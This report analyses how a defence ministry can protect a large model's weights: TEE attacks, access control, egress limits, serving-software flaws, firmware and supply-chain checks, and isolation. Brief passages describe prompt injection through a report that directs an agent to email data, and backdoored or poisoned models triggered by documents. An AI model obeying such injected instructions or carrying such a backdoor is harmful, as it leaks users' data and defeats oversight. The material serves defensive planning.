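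| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | On Intel TDX, reads a protected virtual machine's memory and forges attestation | One brief visit to install $159 worth of parts, and control of the server's software |

Intel plans to replace SGX, an older TEE, with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

TEE.fail also affects NVIDIA's GPUs indirectly. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used stolen attestation keys to make AI workloads running without TEE protection appear protected. The ministry's key service could accept a forged attestation report and release the data keys to an attacker's ordinary server.

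DDRop is the first attack to alter the contents of DDR5 memory in this way, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). An optional stronger setting in Intel TDX stops DDRop from reading another customer's virtual machine, but De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues could still forge attestation with that setting on (*DDRop*, 2026).

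Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change memory protected by AMD SEV-SNP and forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a leak of data from AMD's protected virtual machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software can extract the secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Physical security does not stop these attacks, so the ministry has to follow the manufacturers' security notices, install any fixes, and remove vulnerable versions from its list of reference values.

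### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the physical attacks work, but they consider them outside the scope of their protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Arm took the same position on Battering RAM.

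According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix would require changing the encryption hardware inside processors, which is not realistic as of 2026. An earlier version of SGX for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack, but its makers discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance.

The manufacturers published these limits in advance, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even from the cloud provider, which owns the building and the servers. RAND's SL4 requirements also include a TEE with protection against physical attacks, so a ministry can't claim to meet them with current Intel or AMD servers alone. How much this matters depends on where the server is.

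At a guarded military site, the manufacturers' position is mostly reasonable, because guards and cleared staff provide the protection that the chip lacks. The main remaining risks are a corrupt technician and a server that someone tampered with before delivery. The ministry can inspect memory modules when they arrive and after every repair, seal the cases, and require at least two people for any work on a server.

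An attacker might not need to enter the site, though. With TEE.fail, a foreign intelligence service could buy the same type of server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to forge reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that the TEE.fail researchers made a report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attacker would also need the encrypted weights and a connection to the ministry's key service. The ministry can make this attack harder by registering each of its processors and rejecting reports from any others.

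The reply is much weaker for a commercial data centre, because it excludes some of the people the customer most wants protection from. SecurityWeek lists rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement among the plausible attackers. *TEE Anchor* rightly points out that a well-guarded data centre is harder to attack than an office, but the provider controls the guards, and a foreign government might order the provider to let someone in. Confidential computing still helps, because a remote administrator can no longer simply copy the memory. The ministry should treat confidential computing as a way to trust fewer people, and use the contract to require locked cages and escorted maintenance.

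The vendor has the same problem with the ministry if its model runs on the ministry's premises, because the ministry's staff would have all the physical access they need to attack the TEE.

**Captured field equipment.** An enemy who captures a server has unlimited time to attack it, so the ministry should take "out of scope" to mean it can expect no protection from the TEE. If the server is still running, the ministry should assume the enemy can get the weights. If it is off, the encrypted weights on its disk stay safe as long as the enemy can't also get the key.

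Keeping the key at a distance is difficult for a vehicle or forward base that must restart its model without a connection to headquarters. A hardware security module with tamper sensors would help, as would requiring an operator's card and PIN at every start. The ministry should also send only models whose loss it can accept, and remove a captured server from the verifier's list immediately, before the enemy can use its attestation key to request other models.

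## Role-based access control for weights and pipelines

HSMs and attestation verifiers enforce rules that people write. They decide which software goes on the approved list, which documents go into fine-tuning and which models the ministry signs. A person who can do all of this can steal or poison the model without breaking any encryption. *Role-based access control* (RBAC) divides these powers by giving permissions to job roles instead of individuals.

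### Users, roles and permissions

The standard definition comes from Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*. Its core model has six parts:

- A *user* is a person.
- A *role* is a job function, such as trainer.
- A *permission* is approval to perform an operation on an object, such as reading a weights file.
- *User assignment* (UA) is a list of pairs that says which users have which roles.
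- *Permission assignment* (PA) is a list of pairs that says which roles have which permissions.
- A *session* is a period of work in which one user activates some or all of their assigned roles.

Users get permissions only through roles, and only while those roles are active. For a session *s*:

permissions(*s*) = all *p* such that (*p*, *r*) is in PA for some role *r* active in *s*

For example, an engineer may have both the data engineer and the trainer role. If she activates only the first, she can add documents but can't start a training run. Malware that takes over her session has the same limits if activating the second role requires a new login. When she changes jobs, an administrator deletes her entries from UA instead of searching every file for her name.

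*Separation of duties* is a constraint on these lists. A static rule specifies a set of roles and a number *n*, and no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. Under the rule ({trainer, release approver}, 2), nobody may hold both roles. A dynamic rule lets a user hold both but not activate them at the same time. It would not stop someone from altering a model as a trainer on Monday and approving it on Tuesday, so the ministry should use static rules to protect its weights.

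Many organisations arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of those below it. A "head of AI" role above both trainer and release approver would defeat the rule that no one may hold both roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues therefore count inherited roles as well as assigned ones.

### Six roles for the one-terabyte model

The ministry could divide the work on its model like this:

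| Role | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Add and remove fine-tuning documents | Start training or read weights |
| Trainer | Run fine-tuning jobs and save the results as candidates | Put a model into service |
| Release approver | Test candidates and sign the ones that pass | Change data or weights |
| Serving operator | Start and stop servers, which load only signed models | Sign models or change key settings |
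| Key custodian | Create, replace and disable keys, and set which machines may use them | Read stored weights or log in to servers |
| Auditor | Read all logs and role assignments | Change anything |

Six roles make 15 possible pairs, and no one person should hold any of these 11:

| Forbidden pair | What one person could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Data engineer and release approver | Plant poisoned documents, then approve the model trained on them |
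| Trainer and release approver | Put a backdoor in the weights, then sign them |
| Serving operator and release approver | Sign an old version with a known flaw and put it into service |
| Key custodian and release approver | Weaken the rules on the signing key, then sign an altered model alone |
| Trainer and key custodian | Copy the encrypted weights from storage and authorise a private machine to decrypt them |
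| Serving operator and key custodian | Start a server that copies out the weights and authorise it to receive the keys |
| Auditor and any of the other five | Steal or alter the model, then overlook the evidence |

Separating the roles in the first four rows prevents alteration, separating those in the next two prevents theft, and the last separation makes both harder to hide. A small team can tolerate one person holding both roles in any of the remaining four pairs. If one person is data engineer, trainer and serving operator, four people could fill all six roles, or eight if five officers hold cards for the signing key. But the release approvers' tests would then be the only check on that person's work. Tests often miss backdoors, so a larger team should split those jobs too.

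Separation of duties fails if two people conspire. It also fails if one administrator can edit the user-assignment (UA) list, because that administrator can take any role. The ministry should require two people to approve every change to the list and have the auditor regularly compare it with the staff register.

### Clearance, nationality and location

A role describes a job, but access to defence systems also depends on facts about the person and the situation. NIST's question-and-answer page on RBAC gives the example of a hospital doctor, who should see a patient's chart only if they are that patient's attending doctor. Similarly, a serving operator for a logistics model has no reason to read the prompts sent to an intelligence model.

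The ministry could keep one role for each of its six jobs and add conditions, an approach called *attribute-based access control*. The server would let an operator in only if their role is active, their clearance covers the data, their nationality is on the permitted list and they are at an approved site. This is easier than creating a separate role for each combination of six jobs, three clearance levels, four groups of nationalities and five sites, which would require up to 360 roles.

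The system should check these attributes at each login, because an operator may have lost a clearance or taken a laptop abroad since the last one. It must also check the attributes of the right person, as Microsoft's support for the Pentagon showed.

### The digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The work covered data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle. Microsoft therefore hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who worked on the engineers' behalf.

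Engineers in China took on support requests and met escorts on video calls. The engineers sent commands, and the escorts pasted them into the government system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. The contractor advertised a job at $18 an hour that required a clearance but no particular technical skills. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts would have "no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

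The engineer chose the commands without meeting any of the conditions in the access rules, which only the escort met. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal review also checked requests. Neither point addresses the main objection, which is that an engineer doesn't need direct access if an escort will run commands without understanding them. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers abused the arrangement, though ProPublica noted that it would be difficult to know if they had.

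Cost was the main reason for using escorts. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with federal officials for Microsoft, said hiring US citizens to do the work directly would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan obtained by ProPublica did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

The rules changed within six months:

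- **July 2025.** Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country ["should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems"](ProPublica).

- **September 2025.** The Pentagon limited this work to people from "non-adversarial countries", according to ProPublica. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they are working on, and logs must identify both people, their countries of origin and the commands they ran. This is looser than Hegseth's statement, since it still allows escorted engineers from other foreign countries.
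- **December 2025.** President Trump signed a defence law that bars anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems, as Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, reported. The ban applies even if a US citizen supervises the work.

Summaries of the law disagree about whom it covers. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, as do Dudley and Burke. The difference matters for a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Shanghai. A contractor should record each person's citizenship and location, and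 have its lawyers check the statute before granting access to anyone in such a position.

### Machine identities

Ferraiolo and colleagues defined users as people for simplicity, but noted that the definition could extend to machines and "intelligent autonomous agents". In a modern pipeline, programs probably hold most of the credentials. Build jobs, serving programs, backup tools and many AI agents log in to other systems.

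Each program needs its own identity, because a shared account makes it impossible to tell from the logs which program did what. Its role should also be narrower than a person's. If an analyst who can read reports and send email asks an agent to summarise some reports, the agent needs only permission to read. If that is its only permission, an attacker who hides an instruction in a report can't make the agent email the contents to someone.

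Many programs still log in with a permanent key, which a thief can use until somebody cancels it. *Short-lived credentials* expire within minutes or hours, and the program gets a new one by proving its identity again. PyPI's version for software releases is called *trusted publishing*:

1. The project's owner tells PyPI which code repository and release procedure may publish the package.
2. When that procedure runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity.
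3. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that expires after 15 minutes.

If the LiteLLM project had used trusted publishing and kept no permanent token, the altered Trivy scanner would have found no lasting credential for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious LiteLLM versions came out five days after the altered scanner, so a 15-minute token stolen early in that period would have expired long before the upload.

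Trusted publishing might still have failed, because LiteLLM's build steps all shared one environment. If the release step had permission to request a token, the scanner could have requested one too and published a malicious version immediately. Separation of duties applies to programs too, so the program that scans the code must not be able to release it. LiteLLM would also have needed a separate publishing job that ran no outside tools.

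Short-lived credentials would also have helped the organisations whose keys the attackers collected. A key that lasts an hour is useless to a criminal who buys it a month later, but malware can still use it immediately. In the European Commission's case, the attackers used a stolen key to create another. A program's role should therefore not let it create credentials unless that is its job.

### Two-person approval

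In May 2025 Anthropic described how it controls employees' access to model weights under ASL-3, an internal security standard that it first applied to Claude Opus 4. An employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason for the request. A second person must then authorise it, and the permission expires after a limited time. An attacker can't reach the weights by taking over just one employee's account, and the security team can check each request.

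The vendor of the ministry's model should have a similar rule for its master copy. The ministry needs such a rule for any direct access to the weights, in addition to the approvals its HSM requires for using keys.

However, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Requiring a second person to approve their requests makes theft harder, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole would stop a determined insider. It also excluded state attackers that specifically target the company. A defence ministry has to plan for both, since a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit someone with this kind of access.

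The second person must also understand the request. An approver who accepts 40 requests a day without reading them provides no more protection than an escort who pastes in unfamiliar commands. The ministry could occasionally test approvers by sending them a request they should refuse.

### Egress limits

An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, it called its egress limits preliminary. It expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of the system would still find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

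Copying the one-terabyte model out takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, and a limit of 10 megabits per second raises that to about 9.3 days. But a thief can compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated that an attacker could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. A thief can accept a much slower and more damaging compression method than a company running the model would, and then repair the model with some further training.

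| Compression | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 8 times | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |

The 8-times row is probably the fairest for the ministry's model, which already uses only eight bits per weight. Brown and colleagues started from models with 16 bits per weight, so compressing them 16 times leaves about one bit. Reducing the ministry's model to one bit per weight would make it eight times smaller.

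The evidence for 16-fold compression comes mainly from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general-knowledge test after further training on a billion tokens. Evidence for much higher ratios is weaker. Brown and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not on how well the model worked. Nobody knows how well a trillion-parameter model would work after compression.

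Brown and colleagues also calculate a thief's chance of success as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. If the ministry has a 10% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds about 38% of the time. Eightfold compression raises this to about 89%, so the ministry needs a lower limit or faster detection. The European Commission would have needed both. At 10 megabits per second, the 91.7 gigabytes taken from it would have transferred in about 20 hours, but its first alerts came five days after the intruders got in.

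A text model can work with a much lower limit. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages a day, or 5,000 words, which is about 30 kilobytes per user and three gigabytes for 100,000 users. Even if all of this were sent during an eight-hour working day, the average would be about 0.8 megabits per second. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying out the uncompressed model would take 93 days, and copying out the eightfold-compressed one would take nearly 12. Images, audio and video would need far more capacity.

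The limit on outbound data has to cover every route out of the data centre, including logs, backups and copies to other data centres. A full backup of the model is a terabyte, so it needs a separate route that opens only with two people's approval. The device that enforces the limit must be outside the control of anyone who can log in to the servers. These measures do not stop an insider from copying the model to a portable drive.

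Brown and colleagues also recommend *watermarking* the weights, which means hiding a pattern in them that helps the owner trace a stolen copy. Watermarking is cheap and fairly robust, but it is useful only after the theft.

### The cost to researchers

Researchers rightly complain that tight access controls slow their work. If 20 researchers each need approval twice a day and wait 15 minutes per approval, the team loses a combined ten hours a day. Nevo concedes that security trades off against speed, and argues that a company that invests heavily in security alone may fall behind its competitors.

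Companies have published little evidence of how much strict access controls slow down work. Anthropic says that its extra checks on code changes have not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes, but it gives no figures and has an interest in making this claim. It also lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work. Such exceptions weaken security, and strict rules encourage them because staff who can't do their jobs within the rules will look for ways around them.

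Most research doesn't require a copy of the weights, because a researcher can usually send an experiment to a controlled service that runs it on the model and returns the results. Nevo recommends this kind of access for insiders, with rate limits, and would allow the most flexible access to highly sensitive material only on isolated networks. If such a service handled nine in ten of the team's requests without individual approval, the daily delay would fall from ten hours to one.

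The ministry should therefore keep two-person approval for rare actions such as copying weights, as it does with its HSM, and measure how long people wait for approval. It also needs an emergency procedure for a model that fails at night during an operation. One officer could get immediate access for an hour, with an automatic alert to the auditor and a review the next morning.

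## Serving software, firmware and chips

Access rules work only if the machines that enforce them do what their owner intends. The ministry can limit who may start a server, but a flaw in the serving program may let anyone who can query it take control of it. Several more layers lie beneath that program, and an attacker who controls one can usually interfere with those above it.

| Layer | What an attacker who controls it gains | Main checks |
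|---|---|---|
| Serving program | The decrypted weights, users' prompts, and control over the answers | Prompt updates, a login for every connection |
| *Containers*, which keep programs on one machine apart, and the *scheduler*, which assigns jobs to machines | Other programs on the machine, or jobs across the whole cluster | Separate machines for sensitive models, few administrators |
| Operating system | Everything its programs keep in ordinary memory | Secure boot, and a TEE for the weights |
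| Firmware and management controllers | Control that survives reinstalling the operating system | Signed firmware, measurement, a separate management network |
| Accelerator (the AI chip) | The weights during calculation, or the power to corrupt results | Signed firmware, attestation, clearing memory between users |
| Building | Physical access to all the equipment | Guards, two-person rules, shielding |

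### Flaws in serving programs

The serving program is the most exposed layer because it must accept user input while holding the decrypted weights. A TEE does not help against a flaw in a program running inside it.

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is a popular open-source program for running models. On 15 May 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz reported three flaws to NVIDIA that an attacker could combine to take over a Triton server without logging in. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the attacker could then steal the server's models, read users' data or change its answers. NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August, 81 days after the report.

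Individually, the flaws looked less serious. SecurityWeek reported that two were rated "high" severity and the third "medium". A ministry that prioritised only "critical" fixes could have left all three unpatched.

The vLLM serving program had a security emergency in February 2026. An outsider could run commands on a server with a video model by sending it a link to a malicious video. A default installation required no login, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and describes the result as full compromise of the system, which would include any weights the server could read. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*.

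Part of the problem was in a video decoder that vLLM relies on, and vLLM is a component of several Red Hat products. A ministry that had bought one of those products might not have known it was running either program, but an SBOM can list such components. Red Hat offered no workaround that met its own criteria, so the ministry would have had to update the software or switch the service off.

A flaw can become public before there is an update to fix it. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes such a case from October in LMCache, an add-on for vLLM. The flaw affected servers that ran LMCache in a particular mode and let other machines connect to it. Until a fix was available, users could protect themselves by blocking outside connections. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.9 up to, but not including,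 0.5.6 as vulnerable, so 0.5.6 presumably contains the fix.

Attackers have exploited a flaw in GPUStack, software that manages groups of AI chips and the models on them. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) explains that the flaw let anyone become an administrator in one configuration. Suriq, which sells security monitoring, advises users to install version 2.2.2 and then cancel any access keys that intruders may have created.

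The network in the ministry's classified region is closed to outsiders, but a malicious employee or an infected workstation inside it can still send queries to the server. The ministry should therefore put a gateway in front of each serving program that checks every user's login and records the queries.

### Containers, drivers and cluster managers

If several programs share a server, the ministry relies on containers or virtual machines to keep them apart. Wiz has also found two "container escapes" in NVIDIA software, flaws that let a program break out of its container into the host machine. The surest protection is to run the one-terabyte model on a separate machine from less trusted programs. The model needs a whole eight-GPU server anyway, so separating it takes little extra hardware.

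The drivers that connect the operating system to the GPUs are another large source of flaws. On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU drivers and in its software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The drivers had 98 of these vulnerabilities, and NVIDIA rated 63 of those 98 as high severity.

A week earlier, NVIDIA had disclosed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that one was a login credential built into the software, with a severity of 9.8. Changing administrators' passwords does not remove such a credential. Users had to upgrade to version 2.0.

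### Management controllers

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a *baseboard management controller* (BMC). Administrators use it to remotely restart the server, change its startup settings and install firmware. It works independently of the operating system, so security software on the server may not detect what it does.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how an attacker could move from the BMC to the UEFI firmware, which starts the server and loads its operating system. Malware there can survive a new operating system and even a new disk. An attacker could also plant it while renting the whole machine from a cloud provider, so the ministry should ask how its provider checks servers between customers.

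Attackers have already exploited a BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which CISA has added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Cyber Security News. In a data centre, the damage can spread because the same management network usually reaches every server. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* calls this layer a "blast radius multiplier". The ministry should keep BMCs on their own network, give each one a different password and allow connections only from a few administrators' machines.

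### Secure boot and firmware measurement

Two methods can reveal or block altered firmware when a server starts.

With *secure boot*, each program checks the digital signature of the next one before running it:

1. A small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the hardware checks the firmware.
2. The firmware checks the boot loader, which finds the operating system.
3. The boot loader checks the core of the operating system.

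If a signature is wrong, the server stops. Everything depends on the first program, called the *root of trust*, because nothing checks it.

*Measurement* records what ran, without stopping anything. Before each program starts, the one before it computes its hash and adds it to a register in a security chip:

new register value = SHA-256(old register value joined to the program's hash)

Software can only add another hash to the register, not write an arbitrary value, and the register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. If the firmware has changed, the final value will differ from the expected one, and malware that loads later can't correct it by adding another hash. The server can then send the signed result to a verifier, as in attestation.

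The ministry needs both secure boot and measurement. Like any signature check, secure boot accepts an old signed version of the firmware with a known flaw. Measurement would reveal it if the verifier's reference values are up to date. Neither method detects firmware that an attacker altered before the manufacturer signed it, or a chip that reports false measurements.

The GPUs need their own checks. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a GPU's memory is not properly cleared, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. They also cite research in which an attack on GPU memory changed stored values and badly reduced a model's accuracy. A ministry that doesn't share its GPUs avoids most of the risk of leaked data and much of the risk of altered values.

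### Where chips and boards come from

A *hardware bill of materials* (HBOM) lists a product's physical parts, such as chips, boards and power supplies, with their makers and part numbers. If a network chip turns out to have a serious flaw, the ministry can use HBOMs to find the servers that contain the chip, as it uses SBOMs to find LiteLLM.

An HBOM is less useful against deliberate tampering. An inspector who compares a board with its list can notice an extra chip, but an altered chip with the right markings will still match. Some products generate the list automatically, and Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a sales proposal for the Department of War, offers to do this for software, firmware and hardware. Any tool that relies on identifying data read from the parts has the same weakness, because an altered part can supply false data.

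Buyers can also check suppliers against SCS 9001, a supply-chain security standard from the American industry association TIA that covers traceability and protection against tampering. A government tender in Paraguay for modular data centres requires it. Certification shows that a supplier has suitable procedures but does not prove that a particular board is genuine. ICT Today (2026) calls component provenance a persistent challenge for data centres. The ministry has limited bargaining power because few companies make advanced AI chips.

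The most direct check is to inspect the delivered equipment. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, list X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also propose that the buyer test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware, produce valid attestation and stop the rest of the server from reading their memory.

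Inspecting a random sample of servers can reveal a fault that every chip shares, but it can easily miss a few altered machines. Suppose someone has tampered with 10 of 1,000 servers, and inspectors always recognise tampering when they see it. If they check 50 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered server. They would have to check about 260 for a 95% chance. If the attacker had altered only one server, they would have a 5% chance of finding it by checking 50. The ministry should therefore inspect every server that will hold the weights or the keys, and sample the rest.

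Hiding where equipment is going can also make targeted tampering harder. An attacker who can't tell which of a supplier's servers a ministry will receive has to alter many of them, and each altered server adds to the risk of discovery.

### Proven and alleged tampering

States have tampered with hardware on its way to a target. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the NSA intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the packages on. In September 2024, pagers used by Hezbollah blew up across Lebanon. Israel had filled them with explosives and sold them to the group through front companies. Neither operation involved AI chips, but both show that an intelligence service can interfere with equipment before the customer receives it.

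The best-known claim about servers has much weaker support. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on motherboards from the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the magazine did not produce an altered board. A ministry should not treat this story as evidence of how often such attacks happen.

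The public evidence of attacks on AI hardware is mainly laboratory work, such as the DDRop attack on server memory. Guo and Tomlinson write that states target accelerators and servers to install backdoors, but the only attacks they name are two on AI software. They also point out that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests and occasionally make calculation errors. If one of the ministry's GPUs gives strange results, a defect is a much more likely explanation than sabotage.

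### The SL5 standard

RAND's SL5 describes what a site should withstand, but builders need detailed requirements. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and former officials, published the first draft of a standard. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, from access control to personnel.

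The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore begins with facilities, hardware and workforce, which are slow to change. A company can install new software in a week, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished building, and chip designers must include security features before they send a design to the factory. Vetting and training staff for the most sensitive jobs also takes a long time.

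The main requirements include:

- **Network.** The whole network has no outside connections. Inside it, separate "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and run only tested, signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave them.
- **Building.** Sensitive areas have no windows or wireless devices, and at least two authorised people must be present. Metal enclosures around the racks weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.
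- **Staff.** Five sensitivity levels determine how closely a company vets and monitors each employee.
- **Connections between sites.** Traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose it.

Fourteen of the 43 controls are in the two families on acquisition and supply-chain risk. A company must keep an inventory of its direct suppliers, assess them continuously, and write its security requirements into contracts that also bind their subcontractors. It should have more than one source for critical parts where it can. Chip makers must protect their products against tampering from design through manufacture. But ten of these 14 controls mostly refer to existing NIST guidance, so the draft adds less for suppliers in general than for chip makers.

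No current chip meets all the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the server's main processor for some of its protection, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. The draft also leaves important numbers undecided, including the limit on outbound data.

The draft is written for AI companies, especially those close to automating their own research, so for the ministry it is most relevant to the vendor's master copy. The classified region, by contrast, already meets Level 6, which the full SL5 standard will build on. There are other candidates besides SL5. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop also lists a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres.

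### The case for a national programme

Nevo argues in an essay for IFP, an American think tank, that the government should pay for much of this work, because commercial pressure alone will not produce enough security. Some of the necessary expertise, such as how to protect against tampering, is also secret and belongs to the government.

Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Larger sites, owned by the government and operated with private partners, would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware and software from manufacture to use, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with a delivery. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months to test their defences.

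Cost is the simplest objection. The pilot sites are easier to justify than the large ones because a ministry that only needs to run a model can do so on a few racks.

Timing is a more serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, the models that most need SL5 could exist before the first site is ready. A faster programme would have to use chips already on sale, despite their security gaps.

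The deepest disagreement is about whether any measures would work. Some of RAND's experts doubted that they would. The attacker in SL5 has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and up to $1 billion for one operation. That attacker needs only one bribable employee or one unknown flaw, and the defender has to keep using the file. Supporters can reply that SL5 was never meant to guarantee that every such attack would be stopped. Nobody has built an SL5 site, so neither side has test results.

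Organisations may also find isolation and supplier checks too inconvenient, adopt something weaker and still call it SL5. The draft makes this easier by letting a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues list that as an open question. Government inspection would be better for any site that holds defence models.

A national programme is worthwhile even if SL5 proves unreachable, because better firmware checks and regular test attacks also help against criminals and less determined states. But the ministry should not assume that its weights can never leak. It should keep the most sensitive documents out of fine-tuning and let the model look them up when needed, so that a thief who gets the weights does not also get the documents.

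### What isolation achieves

An *air-gapped* network has no connection to any outside network. This removes the easiest routes for an attacker. Someone on the internet can't send a malicious query to the ministry's vLLM server, and malware that gets inside can't fetch instructions or send out the weights.

Malware can do damage without instructions from outside. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian uranium plant, which it most likely reached on removable drives. A backdoored model doesn't need a connection either, because its trigger can arrive in an ordinary document.

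The ministry also has to bring new weights, security fixes, vulnerability lists and replacement parts across its air gaps, and all of them come from suppliers. If an attacker compromises a supplier's systems, the ministry's staff will carry the attacker's code across the gap themselves, with a valid signature on it.

Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. The screening would cover documents and images as well as programs, since a model can read hidden instructions in any of them. Staff would record which version of the screening software checked each file, so they could recheck it when better software became available. Thiergart and colleagues concede in the draft that even the best detection available can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

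Data leaving the system needs as much care as data coming in. A drive that brings in an update can carry model weights out, so the ministry should destroy the drive or keep it inside. For updates delivered by cable, a *data diode* avoids this problem because it can physically send data in only one direction. The ministry should not return faulty disks or old servers to the manufacturer with readable data on them.

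The gap also delays fixes. Suppose the ministry brings in updates every Monday and tests them for three days. A fix released on a Tuesday will reach the servers nine days later, and anyone already inside the network can exploit the flaw until then. But the delay works as a cooldown against malicious releases, so the ministry should keep it for routine updates. Urgent fixes need a faster route, with two people confirming each one directly with the supplier.

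## Supplier exclusion and dependence

Even on an isolated network, the ministry depends on suppliers that may stop delivering updates. So far, supply-chain risk has mostly meant an outsider attacking through a supplier, but governments also use the term for risks from the supplier itself. A foreign company may be hostile, or its government may order it to tamper with its products. Signatures don't protect against a hostile supplier, because it holds the signing key. A friendly company may go bankrupt, lose permission to sell its model, or refuse to let the military use it for certain tasks.

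### Foreign models and section 1532

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which bars engineers in China from Pentagon cloud systems, also bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models openly, or from its parent firm, High Flyer (section 1532). The secretary of defense can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for military activities that support functions such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A unit could therefore ask for a waiver to test a DeepSeek model for weaknesses. Section 6604 requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

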